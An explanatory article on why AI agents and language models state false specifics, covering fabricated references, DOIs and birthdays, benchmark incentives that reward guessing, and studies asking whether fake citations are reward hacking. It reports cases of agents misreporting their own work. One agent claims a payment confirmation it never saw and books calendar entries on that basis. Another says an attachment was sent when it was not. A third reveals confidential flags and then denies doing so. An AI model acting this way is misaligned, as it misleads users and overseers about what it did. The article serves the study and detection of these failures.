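A good comparison with the fake HTTP/3 report is CVE-2026-92392, a serious flaw that Anthropic's scanner helped find in September 2026. It concerned HTTP/2, the previous version of the protocol, and also involved a malicious server corrupting curl's memory. Stenberg explains that curl freed a piece of memory but kept a pointer to it, and data from the server could then end up in the same place. In rare conditions, the server could make curl run the attacker's code.

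Summaries of the two reports would sound much the same, but the HTTP/2 report came with a Docker image, a packaged environment in which the maintainers could run the attack. They confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release of curl forward by two weeks.

The fake report also contained code to run, so including a test doesn't prove a report's claims. Until somebody runs the test, it only adds more specific details. Running it gives the maintainers their own observation, which doesn't depend on whether the reporter or the reporter's AI described an earlier run truthfully. If the report names a function that doesn't exist, for example, the maintainers will find that a debugger can't stop there.

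The test must also be able to fail. If a crash occurs with the faulty code and stops once the maintainers correct it, the crash is evidence of the flaw. The WebSocket server's message would have appeared both before and after a correction, so it wasn't evidence of one. This is one reason Stenberg asks reporters for a self-contained script or program that triggers the problem. The developers can later turn it into a permanent test of their fix.

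Even a good test doesn't show how much a problem matters. Anthropic's 45 findings also came with reproducers, but most were not vulnerabilities. Many AI-found flaws depend on combinations of options that hardly anyone would use, and maintainers have to judge whether such a flaw could hurt a real user.

### What agents say they saw

A maintainer can rerun a crash test, but a claim that an agent read a web page or sent an email can only be checked against a record made at the time. Yang and colleagues used such records to find false claims in coding agents' work reports. Agents that operate a web browser also make false claims about their work.

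*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares an agent's claims with the screenshots from its run. In one run, the agent had to look up an image-captioning model and report its performance. It opened the right paper. The abstract gives a 2.8% improvement in CIDEr, a score for how closely a machine's captions match human-written ones, but the agent reported a 6.2% improvement.

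The paper exists and the agent had its abstract on the screen, so a log showing only that the agent opened the page would count as evidence for the false number. Someone has to compare the number with the text to find the error.

Rosset and colleagues call an agent's claim a *contradiction* if the evidence shows something else, and a *fabrication* if there is no evidence for it at all, such as a price that appears in none of the screenshots. Both can also concern actions, as when an agent reports a step it could have taken but didn't, or one that was never possible.

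The program counted these errors in three sets of web tasks. GPT-5 made 0.40 to 0.50 of them per run on average, and Fara-7B, a much smaller model from Microsoft, made 0.82 to 1.08. One run can contain several errors, so these averages don't give the share of runs with a false claim. The count also relies on a language model's judgement, though the program agreed with human annotators on whether a task had succeeded about as well as they agreed with each other.

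Errors in the tool calls themselves, including calls to tools that don't exist and calls with wrong arguments, were much rarer, at 0.02 to 0.05 per run. This is probably because software often rejects a malformed call immediately, so the agent can correct it, whereas no software rejects a wrong number in the final answer.

Human annotators also missed some of the failures. After seeing the program's reasoning, they changed 34 of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the program, but they could check its reasons against the screenshots.

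### What agents say they did

False claims about actions can be worse than false numbers because an agent may base later actions on them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI safety institutes of South Korea and Singapore, tested three agents on 12 everyday tasks, including booking flights through a browser and entering them in a calendar.

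In one reported run, the agent clicked the Pay button. The browser tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot to see any changes, but the agent only waited. It then wrote that it could see a dialog confirming the payment. No tool output had shown such a dialog, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form with its Pay button.

The agent clicked again and, without taking a snapshot, wrote that it could now see the reservation details. It then created two Google Calendar events with a reservation number (HT001492), flight numbers, times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. A traveller who later opened the calendar would find a precise entry and have no reason to suspect that the agent had never seen a confirmation.

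In another task, an agent had to email a new employee and attach the staff handbook. It noted that it could not attach the file, but two steps later it sent an email saying the handbook was attached. The language model that graded the run caught this by examining the tool call, which contained no attachment.

A third agent, which was handling a refund, told a customer about internal risk flags that it was supposed to keep confidential. It then reported that it had not revealed them. (Its own notes showed that it knew the rule.)

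Some agents also made up email addresses instead of looking them up in the database they had been given. The correct addresses ended in `angsanacapital.com`, but agents sent messages to `angsana.com` six times, and once each to `angsana.capital` and `angbanacapital.com`. The task involved employee files with passwords and credit card details and, as with packages, a wrong domain is harmless only as long as nobody owns it.

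Baek and colleagues present these as cases and don't give a rate for false claims. They also found that the agents generally performed well, so the cases don't show that agents usually misreport their work.

Another way to test agents is to check what they changed rather than what they say. For *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built working copies of the office services Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Their software compares each service's database before and after the agent's work, then checks the difference against what the task required. If the agent was supposed to post a message, the message has to be in the database. Any unexpected change, such as deleting an unrelated file, also counts as a failure.

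By this standard, nine models completed between 29% and 76% of 224 tasks. A failed task doesn't necessarily lead to a false report, since the agent can report that it didn't finish. But even with the best model, an agent that always reported success would have been wrong on about a quarter of the tasks.

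## How can a model write an exact detail it never learned?

A language model learns what a volume number looks like long before it learns which one belongs to a given paper. Reference lists repeat the same pattern millions of times: a journal title, a number of one to three digits, perhaps an issue number in brackets, and two page numbers, the second larger than the first. But most articles are cited in only a handful of those lists, so the model has few chances to learn their volume numbers. Once it has learned the pattern, it can fill in the numbers for any paper, including one that doesn't exist.

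### Form before content

This order is hard to observe in an ordinary model, because nobody knows exactly which facts its training text contained or how often. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models on made-up biographies. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a birthplace and an employer. They then tested the models on the same people in new sentences, so a model couldn't pass by reciting a sentence from its training.

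The models learned in three phases. They first learned the overall distribution of values, such as how common each birthplace was, without linking values to individuals. Their accuracy on individuals then stayed close to zero for a long time, and the length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. The models started to learn who was born where only after the plateau. A model on the plateau can already complete "was born on" with a well-formed date for anybody, but the date is unrelated to the person. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports the same order, in which a model on the plateau has finished learning the wording of the sentences but has barely started to learn about the people.

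The last phase brings a new problem. As soon as the models knew facts about individuals, they also became overconfident about people who had never appeared in their training. A model that knows nobody spreads its probability over many dates, while one that knows a lot of people tends to favour a particular date even for a stranger. (These models had 44 million parameters, which is tiny compared with commercial ones, so the timing of the phases may not carry over.)

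### A reference assembled from real parts

Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example from marketing. Asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, which groups customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy, GPT-4.1 returned a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. The article doesn't exist, but several parts of the reference do:

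| Part of the reference | Probable origin |
|---|---|
| Chitturi and Raghunathan | Two authors of a real 2007 article on product preferences, with the wrong initials |
| "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | The opening of a real 2005 title, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", with a new ending |
| *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal |
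| Volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10 | None |

The title shows how this can happen one token at a time. The real and invented titles are identical up to the word "Using". The real one continues with "iso-value curves", which is rare in marketing texts, and the invented one with "customer data", which is common in them. If the model has only a weak memory of the real title, the common phrase is more likely to come next, and the rest of the title then has to fit it.

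Even the made-up numbers are plausible. Volume 14 of the journal appeared in 2013, so volume 12 is about right for 2010, and the first issue of a volume normally starts on page 1.

### Which fields the model gets right

To measure how common such errors are, Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, told it to leave a field empty if it was unsure, and checked the 100 references by hand. Of these, 15 were completely correct, 17 matched no known paper, and 68 named a real paper but got at least one detail wrong. Checking only whether each paper exists would have missed the errors in all 68.

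Accuracy rose with the number of citations a paper had received, which Niimi uses as a rough measure of how often its reference appeared in the training data. Niimi scored how closely each generated reference matched the real one and fitted a curve to the scores. The curve's midpoint is at about 90 citations, where Niimi thinks the model begins to shift from inventing references to recalling them. Near-perfect copies started at 1,248 citations.

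Neither number is a sharp threshold. The 1,248 is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the near-perfect group, and the model also made mistakes on papers with far more citations, including one with 19,612. The similarity score can also be high when much of a reference is wrong. One reference with invented co-authors, journal, volume and pages scored 0.798 out of 1.

Niimi then checked the 68 partly correct references field by field. The accuracy of titles and first authors began to improve at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journal names were nearly always wrong below about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers were unreliable even for highly cited papers. This makes sense because blog posts and lecture notes usually identify a paper by its title and first author, and page numbers hardly appear outside reference lists. The pattern also fits the biomedical test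 by Topaz's group, in which models typically got the first author right and made up the others.

The publication year behaved differently. Its accuracy had no relation to citations at all, and Niimi concludes that the model rarely recalls a paper's year and instead picks one from the period when the topic was popular. But the four errors that Niimi prints in full suggest a simpler explanation:

| Paper | Real reference | GPT-4.1's version |
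|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial networks | *Communications of the ACM* 63(11), 139–144, 2020 | *Communications of the ACM* 66(2), 84–96, 2023 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* 33, 9459–9474, 2020 | *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* 11, 945–963, 2023 |
| Switch Transformers | *Journal of Machine Learning Research* 23(120), 1–39, 2022 | *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* 36, 8580–8594, 2023 |
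| Self-supervised learning | *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* 35(1), 857–876, 2021 | *Neural Networks* 163, 326–339, 2023 |

The model gave 2023 as the year every time. The prompt asked for recent papers and included a format example dated 2023, so the model may have taken the year from that example. Topaz's group used a different prompt and found that the year was nearly always correct when a reference's identifier led to the right paper. Niimi's description of years as "essentially unlearned" is therefore probably too strong.

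The invented volume numbers match the wrong year, 2023. *Communications of the ACM* was at volume 63 in 2020, so at one volume a year it would reach 66 in 2023. *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* goes from 33 to 36 over the same period. The required format put the year before the volume, so the model had already written 2023 and continued with a volume number that matched it. Checking that the details of these references agree with each other would therefore not reveal the error.

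The model gave the wrong title, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", for the first paper in the table, which has 19,612 citations. The paper's lead author has two famous papers with nearly identical titles, and several surveys of the field have similar titles. Niimi thinks the model merged them. Frequent repetition in the training data helps less when the data also contains several similar records.

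These findings come from 100 references in one discipline, all generated by GPT-4.1, which is no longer new. But Niimi cites a later test with 1,000 references in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also invented some of them.

### DOIs and birthdays

A DOI is even harder to get right. In a test by Boudourides (2026), reported in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a model wrote the DOI `10.1016/j.jns.2024.120123`. It begins with the code of the publisher Elsevier, followed by the abbreviation of a neurology journal and a year. A model can learn this pattern from thousands of real DOIs. But the last six digits belong to a single article and can't be predicted from anything else about it. The model supplied five DOIs, including this one, for papers citing a study of long COVID, and none was valid.

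In the main part of the test, Boudourides gave gpt-4.1-mini, a smaller version of Niimi's model, the authors, title and year of 50 publications on COVID-19 and asked for the rest of each record. The model supplied a DOI for 12 of them and left it empty for the other 38. All 12 DOIs were wrong; eight led nowhere and four led to other records. Twelve attempts are too few to show that the model never gets a DOI right. A model that was right one time in five would still get all 12 wrong in about 7% of such tests.

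The model's publication dates were more often well formed than correct, and only about one in ten was exactly right. It usually wrote 1 January of the correct year, which was in the prompt.

A larger part of the same work covered about 1,500 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. The model supplied 1,085 birth dates, and 73% of them matched neither of the two databases that Boudourides consulted, even though the comparison required only the year and month to match. Some of the mismatches may be due to gaps or errors in the databases. For Kuno Fischer, who was born on 23 July 1824, the model wrote 22 April 1824. It had apparently learned roughly when Fischer lived, but it filled in a month and day anyway because the format required them.

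### How often a base model has to be wrong

Birthdays are also the main example in a theorem about such errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, consider facts that are *arbitrary*, meaning that no pattern predicts them. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from their name. For a *base model*, which has been through pretraining but not post-training, the theorem gives a minimum error rate:

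err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The terms are as follows:

- *err* is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer. "I don't know" doesn't count as wrong.
- *sr* is the singleton rate, the share of the training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once in the training data.
- *E* is the number of possible wrong answers. A birthday has 364, so 2/E is about half a percentage point.
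- *N* is the number of training examples. The term that contains it allows for chance, and it shrinks as N grows.
- *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they predict a 30% chance. Here, δ takes all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, and compares how often the model produces them with how often they occur in the text it is learning to imitate.

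(The inequality holds with a probability of at least 99% over the random choice of facts and training examples.)

Alan Turing found that the share of items that occur only once in a random sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then about 20% of further questions of the same kind will be about people whose birthday never appeared. The model can only guess those dates, and a guess among 365 days is nearly always wrong. It could decline to answer, but a calibrated base model imitates its training text, and if that text normally gives a date, the model will too.

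The short version of the theorem is that a base model should then get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula guarantees less, and the amount depends on N:

| Training examples (N) | Minimum error rate if sr = 20% and δ = 0 |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | No guarantee, since the formula gives a negative number |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |

If δ is 5 percentage points, each of these minimums falls by 5 points. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate not much above the singleton rate. With 100 million examples, such a model can keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so the short version is a good approximation when there is enough data.

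The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. For example, if 100 birthday statements mention 20 people once each and eight celebrities ten times each, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 28 people are singletons. The error rate is also weighted by how often each person comes up, so someone who asks mostly about obscure people will see an error rate far above 20%.

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that the questions come from the same mix as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. Calibration is the condition that matters most in practice. A model that always answers "I don't know" is never wrong, which is consistent with the theorem because such a model is poorly calibrated (its δ is large). Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, but post-training doesn't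 have to keep it there. In an earlier paper, Kalai and colleagues show measurements in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Invented birthdays are therefore unavoidable only in a calibrated base model. Kalai and colleagues argue that finished assistants still produce them partly because benchmarks reward guessing.

The theorem doesn't explain invented references very well, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A published work normally appears on its author's website, in a publication server and in other papers, so few references should be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store such records compared with a database of titles. Niimi's results are consistent with this. The page numbers of a paper with 90 citations may appear in dozens of reference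 lists, but GPT-4.1 was only beginning to recall papers with about that many citations.

### Why the model doesn't stop

A gap in a model's knowledge explains why a detail is wrong, but the model could still have written that it didn't know, and it already contains some of the information it would need to do so. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many patterns called features. Some features were active almost only on names that the model could recall facts about, and others almost only on names that it couldn't. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated a feature of the first kind, and the made-up "Turquoise Submarine" activated one of the second.

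The group then changed the strength of these features to test whether they affect the answer. When the group turned up the "unknown" feature, the smallest model declined nearly all of 100 questions about entities it didn't know, and also one about a famous basketball player. With the "known" feature turned up, it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The "known" feature only slightly affected the overall number of refusals, and the effects were weaker in larger models.

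A model can recognise a name without having learned the fact a user asks for, and this can lead it to answer when it shouldn't. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model declines to name a paper by Josh Batson, a researcher it doesn't recognise. When asked for a paper by the better-known Andrej Karpathy, it names "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. His name is familiar enough to weaken the default, even though the model can't name his work. If researchers suppress the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declines this question too.

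A reference to a famous paper invites the same error, since its title and first author are familiar and its page numbers are not.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at how a model ends up answering despite such signals. Just before it writes the first token of a response, a model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The group separated the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", from all the others, and defined a margin for each question x:

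Δ(x) = z(c\*) − z(a\*)

Here z is the score, c\* is the highest-scoring token that begins an answer, and a\* is the highest-scoring token that begins an abstention. The model leans towards answering if the margin Δ is zero or more and towards abstaining if it is negative. The best answering token is e^Δ times as likely as the best abstaining one. In one of the group's examples, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on a question with no known answer, which gives a ratio of about 26. The sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

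The group tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. The models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

The margin did reflect whether a question had an answer. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, it was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post about Llama 3.1 8B, likewise describes a clear internal signal of answerability separate from the model's tendency to abstain.

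To find where the signal gets too little weight, Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into one contribution from each part of the network. They could do this because each part adds its output to a running total. A small set of parts, typically about 5% of the network, was responsible for much of the choice between answering and abstaining. The group calls this set the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The parts that favour answering are mostly in earlier layers. For the first 80% of the layers, the contributions added up in favour of answering, even on questions the model eventually declined. The push towards abstaining came after that and was often too weak to reverse the total.

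Simply strengthening the late push doesn't solve the problem. When the group amplified the parts that favour abstaining by up to three times, the share of unanswerable questions the models answered fell from 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions they declined rose from 32% to 42%. Even with an amplification of 1,000 times, the models answered some unanswerable questions.

A small classifier that took the contributions as separate inputs chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin alone, and it declined only 13% of the answerable questions. So these models contain more information about whether they should answer than they use, and some of it is lost when the network adds the contributions together.

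This explanation is less certain for an invented page number, because the group studied only questions that can't be answered and left out wrong answers to questions that can. "On which pages did this article appear?" usually has an answer, which the model may not have learned. The tested models are also small. The classifier still helped on two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but the strongest commercial models may behave differently, and some, such as Claude Opus 4.8 in the biomedical test, readily decline to answer.

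The study also measures the margin only at the first token of a response, then uses it to describe the whole response. In a reference, that token is usually part of an author's name, which the model may well know. The model writes the page numbers dozens of tokens later, in the middle of a pattern that nearly always continues with digits, and the study did not measure the margin there.

Models can leave a single field blank, as gpt-4.1-mini did for 38 of the 50 DOIs. But the format in that test had a separate field for the DOI, so the model could skip it and return an otherwise complete record. A reference in running text has no separate fields, so a model that didn't know the page numbers would have to interrupt the reference to say so. Hardly any reference in its training data does that.

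## Do training and prompts push models towards invented specifics?

A model that hasn't learned an article's page numbers could leave them out or mark them as unknown, but it often makes them up. There are three main explanations. The simplest is that the model produces the most plausible substitute for the information it lacks. Another is that training rewards answers that look well sourced, whether or not anyone has checked the sources. The model may also just be following a request for references.

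These explanations can all be true at once, but they suggest different remedies. Larger models and better search would help with missing knowledge, while whoever trains the model has to fix a training reward that encourages invention. If the prompt is the cause, users could get fewer invented specifics by changing what they ask for.

### How grading rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains some invented details.

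Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is then p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the penalty has to be:

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, this gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The preprint has 2 here, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

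| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can abstain unless guessing is harmless.

Right-or-wrong grading also favours exact answers over vague ones. If the expected answer is a date, "30 September" might earn a point, while "some time in autumn" gets nothing even if it's true. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) notes that standard question-answering tests penalise correct answers for being less specific than the reference answer. It also cites rating guidelines under which human and AI judges should prefer the more specific answer. These guidelines come from published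 research, and commercial developers may give their raters different instructions.

Developers use test scores to choose data, methods and finished models, so the scores can influence a model even if nobody trains it on the tests. Kalai and colleagues tried a safeguard on four leading models, in which each model answered a question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. Similarly, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

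The arithmetic shows which behaviour scores best, but not that any particular model learned to guess for that reason. Kalai and colleagues accept in OpenAI's summary of the work that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The arithmetic also applies most clearly to questions with a single correct answer. An invented reference in an essay is different, because a grader may find it convincing and never check it.

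### Asking for citations before and after post-training

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the reward explanation on references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal would be an answer with real sources, and the stand-in would be an answer that appears to have them. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model.

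The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. Each field has 100 questions of each of three kinds:

- *Known-real* questions call for a work that exists and that many others cite.
- *Obscure-but-real* questions call for a work that exists but has only 2 to 49 citations, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it.
- *Unanswerable* questions have no correct reference, so any reference a model offers is fabricated.

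Naboulsi put the questions to twelve checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from three families of open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each family had a base model, a version trained on example answers, a version further trained on preferences between answers, and the final release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts: a neutral one, one that asked for at least two academic citations, one that permitted uncertainty, and one that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. A program looked up the citations in five databases, and an AI judge with web search reviewed those the program couldn't confirm. An answer with at least one fabricated citation counted as fabricating.

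On the obscure-but-real questions, 4.8% of base models' answers contained fabrications, compared with 56.7% of final releases' answers. This comparison makes the base models look more reliable than they are, because they rarely cite anything. In the OLMo 2 family, for example, 5.3% of the base version's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3% of the final version's.

Most of the rise had already happened after training on example answers, and the two later stages were indistinguishable from each other. This is awkward for the reward explanation, because at that stage a model learns to imitate the examples and receives no reward. (Somebody may have chosen the examples because they looked well sourced, so rewards could still have played an indirect part.)

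The study's clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints and repeated the analysis on all fifteen:

| Checkpoints | Fabricating answers, neutral prompt | Fabricating answers, citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original twelve | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained, original twelve | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base, all fifteen | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
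| Post-trained, all fifteen | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

The request for citations thus had very different effects before and after post-training, with a gap of 47.8 points on twelve checkpoints and 41.5 on fifteen. The original base models improved mainly because they stopped citing when asked to cite, so their improvement is little evidence that they were being careful. The one base model added later, Qwen2.5-72B, got worse, going from 47.8% to 71.7%, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. The rise in post-trained models holds in both analyses.

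A post-trained model has the same knowledge under both prompts, yet the share of answers containing fabrications doubles, so missing knowledge alone can't explain the rise.

A model's internal activity also seems to carry some information about which citations are fake. Naboulsi trained a classifier on the internal activity of one small model, Tülu 3 8B, as it wrote citations. Given one real and one fabricated citation from new questions, the classifier would pick out the fabricated one about 89% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues had measured a similar signal only at the first token of an answer, whereas Naboulsi measured it in the citations themselves. This result doesn't establish that the model recognises a citation as fake, and a classifier trained to separate true from false statements in general didn't work on citations at all.

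A request for citations might also lead to longer answers, which have room for more references of every kind. The prompt for a long answer tested this. Post-trained models fabricated in 45.5% of their answers to it, compared with 73.8% when asked for citations, so length isn't the main cause. However, asking for length had the larger effect in an earlier pilot with one of Anthropic's small Haiku models, so the result may not carry over to commercial models, which the main study didn't include.

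An answer with more citations is also more likely to count as fabricating. If each citation independently had a 40% chance of being fake, an answer with one citation would count as fabricating 40% of the time and an answer with two 64% of the time. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the odds ratio for the gap between base and post-trained models fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no gap. A good part of the gap therefore comes from post-trained models citing more when asked to.

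The percentages are rough. Naboulsi checked 150 citations by hand and found that about one in five of those labelled fabricated were real. The original plan was also to count every database match as genuine, but 8 of the 20 matches in the hand check were fabricated, so the judge reviewed another 6,852 citations. Without that correction, the 47.8-point gap shrinks to 33.5 points, and the difference between requesting citations and requesting length shrinks from 28.4 points to 12.6. Both are still large, but only Naboulsi labelled the hand-checked citations.

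### A grader that counts sources

To test whether a careless grader would prefer the answers with more fake citations, Naboulsi built a simple preference model that used four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. It had no information about whether a cited work existed. On pairs of OLMo 2 answers, it scored the final release's answer higher than the base model's 85.8% of the time.

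When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference almost disappeared, falling to 51.6%. Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewards the number of citations, and doesn't claim that realistic-looking details affect its choices. The evidence on realistic details is thin. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything in most of them. The preference model chose the post-trained answer in 38 of the other 48.

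No developer trained a model with this grader. The result shows that rewarding the number of sources without checking them would favour the models that fabricate more, but it doesn't show whether anyone has trained a model that way.

### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi's main prediction about training was that if models fabricate because fabrication is rewarded, post-training should increase it most on questions about obscure but real works. A model can't recall those works, but a reference to one would look entirely reasonable, so the incentive to fabricate should be strongest there.

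But in the original twelve checkpoints, fabrication rose about as steeply on the obscure questions as on the well-known ones. The odds ratio comparing the two rises was 1.09 per stage of training, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.21. This test would have missed a difference of the expected size about a quarter of the time, which was one reason to add more checkpoints. With fifteen, the chance of detecting such a difference was 83% (or 69% at the strictest threshold the plan might require). If anything, fabrication then rose slightly less on the obscure questions, with a ratio of 0.93 and an interval from 0.86 to 1.01.

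This failed prediction deserves as much weight as the large effect of the prompt, because it was the part of the study meant to separate rewards from other causes. Rewards could still explain a general rise in citations if the grader merely counts sources, since it would then reward extra citations on easy questions too. But models that have learned to follow instructions would also be expected to show a general rise, so this version of the reward explanation no longer makes a distinctive prediction.

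Naboulsi acknowledges that instruction-following could explain the same results. A post-trained model that follows an instruction to "cite sources" but cannot look any up will fabricate some, even if no reward favoured fake ones. Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven".

### What stricter prompts do

If compliance is a large part of the problem, the details of the request should matter. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave 144 questions to four models without search and asked for a paragraph with references for each. They compared a plain request for five references with four stricter versions. One restricted the publication years, one asked for a survey of the field with eight references, one told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, and the last combined all three.

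The table shows the share of the 17,443 resulting references that they could match to a real work:

| Model | Plain request | Restricted years | Survey | No claim of memorised documents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

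Some of the remaining references were real. The program found only a partial match in 36% to 61% of cases. The group checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, but couldn't determine whether the other 15 existed.

Restricting the years did more damage than any other single constraint, even though at most 2.6% of the models' references fell outside the requested years and the models still supplied about five references per answer. A program that checked only the number, format and dates of the references would have passed nearly all of them.

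Missing knowledge and compliance probably both contribute. The permitted date ranges all ended in 2025 and typically covered about five years, so the models had to cite recent papers, which they were less likely to have learned. This lack of knowledge explains why so few of the references were real, and compliance may explain why the models kept supplying five references.

Claude Sonnet did better on the survey, even though it had to supply more references. The average number of confirmed references per answer rose from about 1.9 to 3.8, while the share labelled fabricated hardly changed (15.7% and 16.1%). Asking for more references therefore doesn't always increase the share of fakes, although eight references at that rate still contain more fakes than five. A broad survey gives a model more freedom to choose papers it can recall, and Sonnet may have been able to recall enough of them to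 benefit.

Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, studied 36 academic-style documents from four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, unsupported claims about the subject were the more common problem. The evidence is weak, with an average of only nine documents per system, but it suggests that dropping the requirements can replace bad references with unsupported claims, which are harder to check.

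Across the original twelve checkpoints in Naboulsi's study, a prompt giving models permission to be uncertain reduced the share of answers containing a citation to 31.9%, from 67.7% under the neutral prompt.

### The experiment that would decide

To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to change only the reward. The researcher could train three copies of one model on the same questions, rewarding one for the number of citations without checking them, another only for citations that exist, and the third without regard to citations. The researcher would then test all three with search turned off, with and without a request for sources.

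If rewards cause fabrication, the copy with the unchecked reward should fabricate the most, even when nobody asks for sources. If instruction-following is enough to explain fabrication, the copies should behave similarly, and fabrication should rise mainly when someone asks for sources. If the model lacks the knowledge, rewarding real citations could make it cite less, but not produce many more real citations.

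For a Stanford course project, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Goyal trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to fabricate fewer references. A program looked up every reference the model produced. The model gained one point for each real reference and lost two for each fabricated one, and the total was divided by the number of references. Uncited sentences lowered the score by up to another 0.1. On 40 medical questions that weren't in the training set, with four answers to each, the share of references that were fabricated fell from 85.5% to 76.7%.

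The number of verified references rose from 168 to 287, while the total per answer hardly changed. The model had therefore been able to name more real papers than it did before, which missing knowledge doesn't explain. But over three-quarters of its references were still fabricated, and on one niche question it drifted to famous papers on other subjects. The reward required only that a paper exist. (A stricter reward is possible: *DR Tulu* (2025) describes one that also has a language model judge whether the cited text supports the claim.)

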